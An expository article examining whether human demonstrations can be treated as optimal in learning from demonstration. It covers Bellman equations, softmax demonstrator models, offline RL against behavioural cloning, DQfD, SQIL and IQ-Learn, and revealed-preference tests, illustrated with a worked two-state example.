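# Whether human demonstrations can be treated as optimal behaviour when learning from them

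## Demonstrations, rewards and what "optimal" means

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program on records of behaviour, usually human, rather than giving it hand-written instructions. A demonstration, also called a trajectory, is a recorded sequence of situations and the action a person took in each one. That person is called the demonstrator, whether or not they are an expert. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists examples from many fields: workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments, pilots flying helicopters and drivers navigating traffic.

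Many of these methods assume that the demonstrator chose the best available action each time, or something close to it. People do not always do so. How much that matters depends on what "best" means and on what the program should learn from the demonstrations. Defining either precisely requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can.

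### Choice over time

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action. The reward is a number measuring how good an action is in a state; economists call it utility or payoff.

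The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that comes $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 on every step forever, which adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

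A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be a fixed habit (always brake at amber) or a mixture (brake seven times in ten). The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that someone following the policy can expect from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action in that state is the expected total if they take that action first and then follow the policy. So the value of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by each action's probability under the policy.

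Adding up rewards over a long future looks laborious, but the total from today equals today's reward plus the discounted total from tomorrow. Richard Bellman built the theory of dynamic programming on that recursion in the 1950s, and the equation that expresses it carries Bellman's name. For a given policy $\pi$ it reads

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

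where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ next. The expression in the large brackets is the Q-value of the action. For the best possible policy the equation is

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

The two equations differ only at the front, where the second takes a maximum over actions instead of an average (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The averaging equation evaluates a particular person's behaviour, including their bad habits, whereas the equation with the maximum assumes that every later choice is optimal and so does not depend on how anyone actually behaves.

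### A two-step example

For example, a decision problem might have two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A, the person can stop, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode, or go, which gives no reward and leads to B. In B, the person can turn left for a reward of 10 or right for a reward of 2, and either turn ends the episode.

| State | Action | Immediate reward | What follows | Q-value under the best policy |
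|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 4 | end | 4 |
| A | go | 0 | state B | 9 |
| B | left | 10 | end | 10 |
| B | right | 2 | end | 2 |

We can solve this by working backwards from B. The better action in B is left, so the best value of B is 10. Going from A earns 0 now plus $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while stopping earns 4, so the best value of A is 9. The best policy is to go from A and then turn left in B.

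Now suppose the person always turns right in B. Under that policy, B is worth only 2, and going from A is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Someone who knows they will turn right and cannot change this does better to stop and take the 4. Stopping is therefore a mistake under the equation with the maximum, but a sensible choice under the equation for the person's own policy.

The best action also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.4$, going is worth 4, the same as stopping, so every mixture of the two is equally good. Below 0.4, stopping is the best action.

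### Senses in which a demonstration can be optimal

Demonstrations are optimal in the strictest sense if every recorded action has the highest Q-value under the best policy. This is the classic assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call it often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability. It is also brittle, because someone who turns left 999 times and right once in the same situation violates it, unless the two turns are exactly equal in value.

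Skalse and Abate note that a policy can earn the highest possible total reward and still include bad actions in states it never reaches. If the reward for stopping in A were 12 instead of 4, a person who started in A and always stopped there would lose no reward by having a bad plan for B. An observer could not detect the bad plan, because the record would contain no visits to B.

A looser standard lets any action occur but makes better ones more likely. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adopts it on the ground that strict optimality can be too restrictive for behavioural data, in which inferior actions do turn up. The usual form is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality or noisy optimality:

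$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level. Many papers use its inverse, $\beta = 1/\sigma$, and call it the rationality parameter. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and as it grows, the choice becomes closer to uniformly random. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes the formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Econometricians derive the same formula differently, by treating the noise as factors that the person can see but the analyst cannot.

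With $\sigma = 5$ and the Q-values in the table, the person turns left in B about 83% of the time and goes from A about 73% of the time. Turning right in B has a Q-value 8 lower than turning left, while stopping in A has a Q-value 5 lower than going, so the person makes the worse mistake less often. At $\sigma = 1$, the person stops in A only about 7 times in 1,000 and turns right in B about 3 times in 10,000.

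The formula gives different models of a person depending on which Q-values go into it. In what Skalse and Abate call the Boltzmann-rational version, the Q-values come from the best policy, as in the table, so the person makes mistakes now but evaluates actions as if all later choices will be perfect. In the other common version, maximum causal entropy, the objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, and the value of a state becomes $\sigma \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 5$, B is then worth about 10.9, and the chance of going from A rises from 73% to 76%, which is a small difference in this example.

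Only the ratio of Q-values to noise affects behaviour, so doubling both every reward and $\sigma$ leaves the action probabilities unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a demonstrator who is noisier than expected as one with the expected noise and a scaled-down reward.

Under softmax choice, the best action is the most probable one whatever the noise level, so someone who turns right in B more often than left does not fit the model with these rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of optimal action. A habit or a false belief pushes behaviour in one direction, and averaging over more data does not cancel the effect.

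A further option is to leave the pattern of mistakes open and limit only their total cost. The policy then counts as near-optimal if its value falls short of the best by at most a stated amount $\varepsilon$ in every state:

$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } s$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of this kind for groups of demonstrators of differing skill, such as racing drivers ranging from amateurs to professionals. It still requires one demonstrator in the group to be optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops that requirement and works from demonstrators with declared shortfalls.

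In the two-step example, a person who always goes from A to B and then turns right one time in ten has a shortfall of 0.8 in B and 0.72 in A. Someone who never errs in B but stops in A 16% of the time also has a worst shortfall of 0.8. The bound treats the two people alike, though one errs only in B and the other only in A.

Softmax choice and bounded shortfall are closely related. For a choice from a fixed set of options, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one noise level, and that softmax is the most random (maximum-entropy) behaviour consistent with that shortfall. In state B, $\sigma = 5$ corresponds to an average shortfall of about 1.3. A researcher who knows only a person's average shortfall, and wants to assume nothing more about their mistakes, would therefore model their choices with softmax.

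The definitions so far compare the person's behaviour with what is best under the true transition probabilities and a reward that the analyst has written down. The last definition uses the person's own beliefs, information and goals instead. Suppose somebody in A thinks going has only a 40% chance of reaching B and otherwise yields nothing. Going is then worth $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$ to them, so they stop. That choice is right given their belief, even though the belief is wrong. Stopping is also right for an impatient person whose own discount factor is 0.3.

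Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what follows from each action match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption and describe a case in which researchers could do without it. Professional tennis players have a fairly clear goal when they serve, which is to win the game. If researchers take that goal as given, a player's choice of serve direction is evidence of what the player believes about their chances.

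The most charitable standard counts behaviour as optimal if no other choice would be better given the person's own beliefs and goals. Without limits on what those beliefs and goals can be, any behaviour meets this standard. For example, if every reward is zero, every action is optimal. The standard can rule out behaviour only when something other than the person's choices establishes their beliefs or goals, as in tennis, where the goal is to win.

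### Three uses of the same record

Researchers use demonstrations in three different ways, and whether the demonstrator has to be optimal depends on the use. Suppose a log records 100 visits to state B, and the person turned right in 90 of them and left in 10.

Sometimes the learner already knows the reward, or the log records it next to each action. In chess, for example, anyone can tell a win from a loss. Learning from a fixed log of this kind is called offline reinforcement learning, and Murphy notes that it does not assume the data came from an optimal policy. In the example, the learner finds that left gave a reward of 10 and right gave 2, so it settles on left despite the 90 poor choices in the log. A log with no left turns would be a problem, because the learner cannot experiment to find out what reward an untried action would bring. It therefore matters whether the demonstrators tried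 enough different actions.

Demonstrations can also be used as behaviour to copy. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state and involves no reward. Rawat and Rust write that a program can learn a person's decision rule this way without assuming that the actions were optimal, while Murphy writes that behavioural cloning assumes an expert produced the data. Both are correct, because the demonstrator needs to be good only if the copied policy is meant to perform well. A faithful copy of this log turns right 90% of the time and earns 2.8 on average in B, where 10 was available.

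The remaining use of demonstrations is as evidence of what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning and the dynamic discrete choice models of econometrics infer an unknown reward from demonstrations. This requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, because without one an action carries no information about preference. An analyst who assumes softmax choice and sees a 90–10 split in favour of right concludes that right is worth more than left by $\sigma \log 9$, or about 2.2 times the noise level. If left really is worth 8 more to these people, the analyst has the preference backwards. A program that then maximises the inferred reward turns right every time and gets a reward of 2, which is less than the plain copy gets. More data of the same kind does not help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also concludes that when demonstrators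 are only slightly mistaken about the objective, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

Skalse and Abate point out that, even within inverse reinforcement learning, a reward inferred only to improve imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, so long as the imitation improves, but one inferred to learn what somebody prefers must match them as closely as possible. We also can't tell from the log whether the people who turned right made a mistake. They may have had some reason to prefer right that the figures 10 and 2 leave out, in which case the inferred reward is the better guide and the figures need correcting.

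## Where learning algorithms assume that the demonstrator is optimal

Whether an algorithm needs a good demonstrator usually depends on one term in its update rule or loss function. Q-learning can learn from poor demonstrators as long as the log contains rewards, and several methods that do need a good demonstrator are modified versions of Q-learning.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the Q-value of every action in every state and corrects these estimates one recorded step at a time. If a person in state $s$ took action $a$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, the update is

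$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a single step moves the estimate. The recorded action determines which estimate changes. The update uses the best next action according to the current estimates, whereas SARSA, a related method, uses the action the person took next.

Suppose a log of the two-step problem comes from people who turn left in B only a quarter of the time. Both methods learn from the recorded rewards that left is worth 10 and right is worth 2, but they arrive at different estimates for "go" in A. For each recorded "go", SARSA moves its estimate towards $0.9\times10=9$ if the person then turned left and $0.9\times2=1.8$ if they turned right. With three right turns for every left turn, the estimate settles at 3.6. Q-learning moves its estimate towards 9 for every recorded "go", whichever way the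 person then turned.

| | Using the action taken next | Using the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B | 4 | 10 |
| Q-value of "go" in A | 3.6 | 9 |
| Q-value of "stop" in A | 4 | 4 |
| Better action in A | stop | go |

Stopping is better than going for someone who will keep turning right three times in four, but a program that can turn left every time should go. Q-learning learns this even from demonstrations in which people mostly did something worse.

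Rawat and Rust explain that Q-learning's estimates are certain to converge only if the data keep including every action, even the inferior ones, in every state. A demonstrator who always goes and always turns left leaves out the other actions. A program that collects its own data usually includes them by taking a random action a small fraction of the time, so it learns about the best policy while following a slightly worse one.

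### Actions missing from the log

Without the left turns in the log, no recorded step updates the estimate for turning left, so it keeps its initial value. The maximum is still taken over that value and the 2 for turning right. If the initial value is 0, the estimated value of B is 2 and that of going is 1.8, so the program stops in A. If it is 20, the estimated value of going is 18, so the program goes and then turns left. That happens to be the best policy here, but the program would do the same if turning left had a reward of −50.

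A neural network has no table of starting values, but its guesses about untried actions can be just as arbitrary. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that the network updates towards the highest of these groundless values, and further updates spread it to earlier states. A program that can act for itself will eventually try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but a program that has only the log never gets to try it.

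The problem remains even when the demonstrators are skilled. If everyone in the log correctly turns left, the program has no data to support its estimate for turning right. If that estimate happens to be 20, the program will turn right instead.

Offline reinforcement learning commonly responds with pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the log says little about. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse a version that subtracts a penalty from the reward before each update:

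$$b(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{V}(s,a)\,\iota}{n(s,a)}}+\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(s,a)\,\iota}{n(s,a)}}+\frac{\iota}{n(s,a)}$$

$n(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in the log, with zero counted as one, and $\hat r(s,a)$ is its average recorded reward. $\mathbb{V}(s,a)$ is the variance in the estimated value of the next state, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The penalty shrinks as the log includes more examples of an action.

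Its effect can be seen in a log with 100 stops and 100 "go" actions in A, followed by 25 left turns and 75 right turns in B. Dividing the rewards by ten meets the analysis's requirement that no run earn more than 1 in total, and setting $\iota=1$ keeps the example simple. Converted back to the original units, the pessimistic value of turning left is 7.6, that of going is 6.7 and that of stopping is 3.3. All three are too low, but they are in the right order, so the program goes. If all 100 people had turned right, the value of left would drop to −10 and that of going to about 1.2, and the program would stop. It would collect 4 and miss the 9 because the log contained no left turns. With these numbers, six left turns in the hundred are enough for going to look better than stopping.

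Kumar and colleagues describe a second pessimistic algorithm, which excludes any action whose share of the data falls below a threshold.

Either way, the log does not have to cover everything. Kumar and colleagues measure coverage by a coefficient $C^*$, the smallest number that satisfies

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

where $d^*$ is the share of time that the best policy spends on each state and action, and $\mu$ is the share of the data. Data from the best policy itself give $C^*=1$. Someone who always goes and then turns left a quarter of the time gives $C^*=4$, because left turns are four times rarer in the data than under the best policy. If nobody ever turns left, no finite number will do. Stopping and turning right don't matter for this measure, because the best policy never does either.

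Offline reinforcement learning assumes that someone in the logged data chose well often enough for the good choices to be identifiable from the rewards. This is a weaker assumption than that the demonstrator usually chose well.

### Ranking the demonstrated action first

Other methods put the demonstrator's choice directly into the loss. Hester and colleagues' algorithm, usually shortened to DQfD, is for a program that has a small set of human demonstrations with recorded rewards and will later act for itself. It trains on the demonstrations before it starts acting. Its loss has two Q-learning terms (one looking a single step ahead, the other ten steps), a regularisation term, and a margin term:

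$$J_E(Q)=\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the person took, and the margin $\ell$ is zero for that action and 0.8 for every other. The term reaches zero only when the Q-value of the demonstrated action exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) applies this kind of loss to the behaviour of game players and states the underlying assumption that players intend their actions to maximise their Q-value.

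The margin term is partly meant to limit the values of untried actions. If every demonstrator turned right in B, the Q-learning terms would set the value of right at 2, and the margin term would push the value of left down to 1.2 or lower, regardless of the network's earlier estimate. This is another form of pessimism. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin term on two Atari games, the program started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

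When the demonstrator makes a mistake, the terms of the loss push the value estimates in opposite directions. With left at 10 and right at 2, a recorded right turn produces a margin loss of $10.8-2=8.8$, which training reduces by lowering left and raising right. The Q-learning terms pull both estimates back towards their recorded rewards. If the log has three right turns for every left turn, each action has its own table entry, and the loss uses the published weights without regularisation, the estimates settle at 9.25 for left and 2.25 for right, so the program still turns left. The margin term pulls with a fixed strength, while the Q-learning terms pull harder the further an estimate is from its recorded reward, so the program still ranks the better action first when the mistake loses enough reward. If the two turns had differed by less than about 0.67 in reward, the program would have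 ranked right first and copied the mistake.

After this first phase, the program also learns from its own experience, and the margin term does not apply to that data. The demonstrations stay in its memory permanently, but new data can outweigh them. In 14 of 42 Atari games, the program learned to beat its best demonstration.

Some apparent mistakes in these games came from how researchers recorded the reward. Earlier Atari programs capped every reward at 1, so in the game Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points looked no better than one worth 10. A person chasing the 25,000 would seem to be wasting effort. Hester and colleagues replaced the cap with a logarithmic scale, on which the two rewards become about 10.1 and 2.4. They add that people may also use information missing from the program's description of the state. No reward scale would make choices based on that information look right.

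Without recorded rewards, a learning algorithm has no basis for overriding the demonstrator's choices. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) tests the margin term with and without the Q-learning loss. Without that loss, the task is only to classify the demonstrator's actions. In state B, a program trained on the margin term alone learns to choose the more common turn, so it turns right every time and earns 2 per visit. A program that matched how often the demonstrators made each turn would turn left a quarter of the time and average 4.

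### Treating demonstrated actions as rewarding

A different approach keeps the machinery of Q-learning but makes up the rewards. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, give every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step the program takes for itself a reward of 0. The program then minimises

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},1)+\lambda\,\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{own}},0)$$

where $\delta^2(\mathcal{D},r)$ is the average squared error in the Bellman equation over the data set $\mathcal{D}$ when every reward equals $r$:

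$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D},r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\Big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big)^2$$

The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum. It comes from the maximum causal entropy model of the demonstrator, with the noise level set to 1.

SQIL is meant to help when a clone makes a small error and drifts into a situation that no demonstrator faced, where it has nothing to copy. An action that leads back to demonstrated states has a high Q-value because rewards of 1 follow, so the program learns to recover. Reddy and colleagues show that the method is closely related to cloning with an added penalty on Bellman error. The penalty spreads high values from demonstrated states to neighbouring ones.

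A demonstrated mistake gets the same reward of 1 as a good decision. Suppose the memory holds 100 demonstrated turns in B, 75 of them right, and 100 of the program's own turns, split evenly between right and left. Right turns then have an average reward of $75/125=0.6$ and left turns $25/75=0.33$. The real rewards of 10 and 2 don't affect these averages. The program also learns to steer back towards any state the demonstrators visited, even one they reached only through a mistake.

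Where SQIL fixes the reward in advance, IQ-Learn works it out from the fitted Q-values. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the observation that the Bellman equation can run backwards. If we know the Q-values and the transition probabilities, subtraction gives the reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

They call this the inverse soft Bellman operator. The algorithm searches for the Q-values that maximise

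$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The first part of the objective makes the implied reward of demonstrated actions high, and the second subtracts the value of the starting states so that the program cannot just raise every number. The function $\phi$ keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit. Kang shows that, apart from $\phi$, the objective amounts to fitting a softmax policy to the demonstrator's choices. Many different rewards fit those choices equally well, and $\phi$ only selects one of them.

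Fitting the choices turns a habitual mistake into an apparent preference, and the error can spread to other states. Suppose people in A go half the time and then turn right three times in four. Choices alone do not fix the overall level of the rewards, so we set stopping and turning right at their true values of 4 and 2, and leave out $\phi$. The fitted Q-value of left must then be $\log 3\approx1.1$ below that of right, so left appears to be worth 0.9 instead of 10. This gives B a value of about 2.3. Since people go as often as they stop, going must also have a Q-value of 4, but reaching B accounts for only $0.9\times2.3\approx2.1$ of it. The method assigns the remaining 1.9 to the act of going, whose true reward is zero. A program that maximises these inferred rewards stops in A, and would turn right if it reached B.

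Garg and colleagues warn that errors in human data can propagate. Their most striking evidence that the inferred rewards are accurate is a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The demonstrations there were good, so this result is little evidence that the method can infer accurate rewards from demonstrators with bad habits.

In one offline version, IQ-Learn has the same objective as Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic algorithm, with all rewards set to zero, so CQL with zero rewards is a form of imitation learning.

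### Reducing the demonstrator's influence

A learner that does see rewards can use the demonstrator as an early guide and depend on them less as it gains experience. In *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Che, Zhu and colleagues assume softmax choice based on the optimal Q-values. The program does an ordinary Q-learning update and then corrects the result:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,W(s,a)\Big[\mathbf{1}\{a=a_E\}-\frac{\exp(\eta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\eta Q(s,b))}\Big]$$

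The expression in brackets is 1 minus the predicted probability for the action the demonstrator took, and 0 minus the predicted probability for every other action. The correction is therefore large when the demonstrator's choice was surprising and very small when it was expected. The constant $\eta$ is the inverse of the noise level, and $W$ is the uncertainty in the program's estimate. $W$ falls roughly in proportion to the number of times the program has tried the action.

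Suppose the demonstrator mistakenly turns right in B, with $\eta=1$. At the start both estimates are 0 and $W$ is, say, 1, so the correction raises right by 0.5 and lowers left by 0.5. Once the program has learned that left is worth 10 and right 2, the same right turn is very unlikely under those estimates, so the bracket is close to 1. But after a hundred visits $W$ is about 0.01, so the correction moves each estimate in the wrong direction by only about 0.01, which is too little to change the ranking.

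Che and colleagues tested this on DeepSea, a chain of 50 positions where each step to the right has a tiny cost and the far end holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The program always received a demonstration that walked all the way to the right. When the far end held the bomb, every step of the demonstration was the wrong choice, but the program still learned the optimal behaviour. A demonstrator who always takes the worse action does not fit softmax choice at any noise level, so the assumed model of the demonstrator cannot explain this success. The shrinking weight can explain it, but depends on the program being able to observe rewards and try actions for itself.

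The program can also check each demonstrated action before copying it. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (Jeong, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020), the program copies an action only if its estimated Q-value is at least the average value of the current policy in that state. If the current policy turns left a quarter of the time, its average in B is 4, so left turns pass the test and right turns fail. Che and colleagues object to earlier such filters because the estimates they use are often unreliable and keep changing. The objection is strongest early in training, when the program most needs the demonstrations.

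### Cloning compared with offline reinforcement learning

Behavioural cloning uses none of this machinery. It minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

which raises the probability of whatever the person did, good or bad. The clone therefore inherits the person's errors, and it adds its own whenever it drifts into unfamiliar states.

One might expect offline reinforcement learning to help only when demonstrators are poor. Kumar and colleagues asked whether it could also do better on expert data, and derived a limit on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. They scale rewards so that no run earns more than 1. Leaving out constants, the limits are

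$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H\iota}{N}$$

$$\text{pessimistic offline learning:}\quad x+\sqrt{x},\qquad x=C^*\cdot\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H\iota}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, or 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$. The first term for cloning is the demonstrator's own shortfall, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. Both terms for offline learning do. With two states, a horizon of 10, $C^*=1.02$ and the logarithmic factor ignored, the limits at 1,000 steps are 0.12 for cloning and 0.16 for offline learning. At 10,000 steps they are 0.10 and 0.05. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict actual scores, but they do suggest why a nearly perfect demonstrator might favour cloning when data are scarce and offline learning when they are plentiful.

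If the data come exactly from the best policy, so that $C^*=1$, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over cloning. All the loss then comes from states missing from the log, and without further assumptions neither method can determine the right action there. Kumar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on cloning's worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

Offline reinforcement learning can have an advantage over cloning when the task has few critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway. An offline learner can use the rewards to learn that most directions across the room are fine, while cloning trains the robot to reproduce the demonstrator's exact choices everywhere. On a path along a cliff edge, by contrast, every step is critical. The formal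 result also requires the log to contain every action in every state some minimum number of times. A flawless demonstrator who always took the same action in a given state would not produce such a log, so the theorem concerns experts who vary their behaviour.

Offline learning can also perform better when the program has to start from different situations than the demonstrator did. Even a demonstrator who acted perfectly may have left little data about the states the program now has to handle.

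The third condition involves noisy experts, who sometimes depart from the best actions and so show what happens when they do. If the data cover the states and actions that the best policy visits often, the guarantee for offline learning worsens with the square root of the horizon, while the guarantee for cloning perfect demonstrations worsens with the horizon itself. On long tasks, imperfect demonstrations labelled with rewards can therefore be more useful than perfect demonstrations without rewards.

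Cloning can also use rewards, for example by copying only the runs with the highest total reward. This fails if everyone who chose "go" in A then turned right, and only people who started in B turned left. The best run from A is then one that stops, so the filtered clone stops too. Q-learning combines the "go" from a run that started in A with the left turn from a run that started in B, and finds the route with a reward of 9.

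Another option is to estimate Q-values for the demonstrator's own policy and improve on that policy once. If the demonstrator turns left a quarter of the time, the Q-values in A are 3.6 for going and 4 for stopping, so the improved policy makes the correct turn in B but still stops in A. It takes a second round, calculated with the corrected turn, to find that going is worth 9. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the benefit of repeated improvement grows with the horizon.

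Their experiments only partly support the theory. They compared cloning with CQL on simulated robot tasks, using demonstrations from both scripted controllers and people. The table gives percentage scores averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL on noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | script | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
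| Close, open and grasp | script | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | script | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hammer | human | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door | human | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen | human | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |
| Relocate | human | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The largest gains over cloning came from noisy data, as the theory predicts, but more varied starting positions also helped. In a medium-sized maze, tuned CQL scored 55.9% and cloning 53.2% on the standard expert data. When the expert data covered more varied starting positions, CQL scored 67.0% and cloning 55.2%.

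However, CQL's results depended heavily on tuning. Untuned CQL had a higher average than cloning in one of eleven comparisons (the tasks in the table and four in mazes), and tuned CQL did in eight. The tuning needed no extra trials in the environment, and Kumar and colleagues gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best result from any point in training.

On the four tasks with human demonstrators, tuned CQL scored 7 points higher than cloning on one, 1 point higher on another and 7 points lower on a third, and both scored zero on the last. Scores varied about as much between training runs, so the experiment shows no clear advantage for CQL on these tasks.

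Kang cites recent research that gives another reason for caution about such comparisons: the entire improvement of ValueDICE, an offline imitation method, over a strong cloning baseline came from network design and regularisation. Kang does call pessimism a useful addition to offline reward inference, because it stops a program from assigning wild values to states outside the log. But pessimism does not make the demonstrator's choices any better as evidence of what they wanted.

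## What choices over time can reveal about preferences

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before machine learning researchers were. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy instead of on utility, which nobody could observe. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists now say the buyer has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson's central postulate was that the buyer will not reveal the opposite preference at other prices. In a later study of the theory, Wong quotes Samuelson's claim that this starting point yields "all the elements of the previous analysis".

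### Testing whether purchases are consistent

Suppose someone buys coffee and tea in two different weeks.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 coffees, 6 teas | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 coffees, 2 teas | 20 | 18 |

In week 1, the person could have bought the week 2 bundle for 8 and spent the other 2 on more of either drink. If they always prefer having more, they must strictly prefer the week 1 bundle to the week 2 bundle. But in week 2 they could have bought the week 1 bundle and had 2 left over, so they must also strictly prefer the week 2 bundle. If their preferences are fixed and they always prefer having more, those preferences can't explain both purchases.

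Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A bundle $x^t$ that someone buys at prices $p^t$ is revealed preferred to another bundle $x^s$ if $p^t\cdot x^t\ge p^t\cdot x^s$, and strictly so if the inequality is strict. The axiom rules out any chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Such a chain can include more than two purchases, so someone can violate the axiom even when no two of their purchases conflict directly.

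Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, proved that a finite set of purchases fits a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function exactly when it satisfies the axiom. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit Afriat with the first necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite record. The proof turns on finding a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that

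$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\quad\text{for all } s,t$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle and $\lambda^t$ is what an extra unit of money was worth at the time. A computer can find such numbers, or show that none exist, by linear programming. They also supply a utility function under which every recorded purchase was optimal:

$$U(x)=\min_t\big[u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\big]$$

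The theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but there are usually many. Suppose the person had spent their 20 in week 2 on 2 coffees and 14 teas. That bundle would have cost 16 in week 1, when they spent only 10, so the contradiction disappears. For $c$ coffees and $d$ teas, the utility function $\min(c+d-10,\;3c+d-k)$ fits both purchases whether $k$ is 16 or 18. If $k$ is 16, the person would prefer 2 coffees and 11 teas to 5 of each, but if $k$ is 18, they would prefer 5 of each.

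### Measuring the size of a violation

Real purchases often violate the axiom, and a pass-or-fail test does not distinguish small violations from large ones. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, also called the critical cost-efficiency index. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most $e$ times what the person spent. Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, and the index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which no violation remains.

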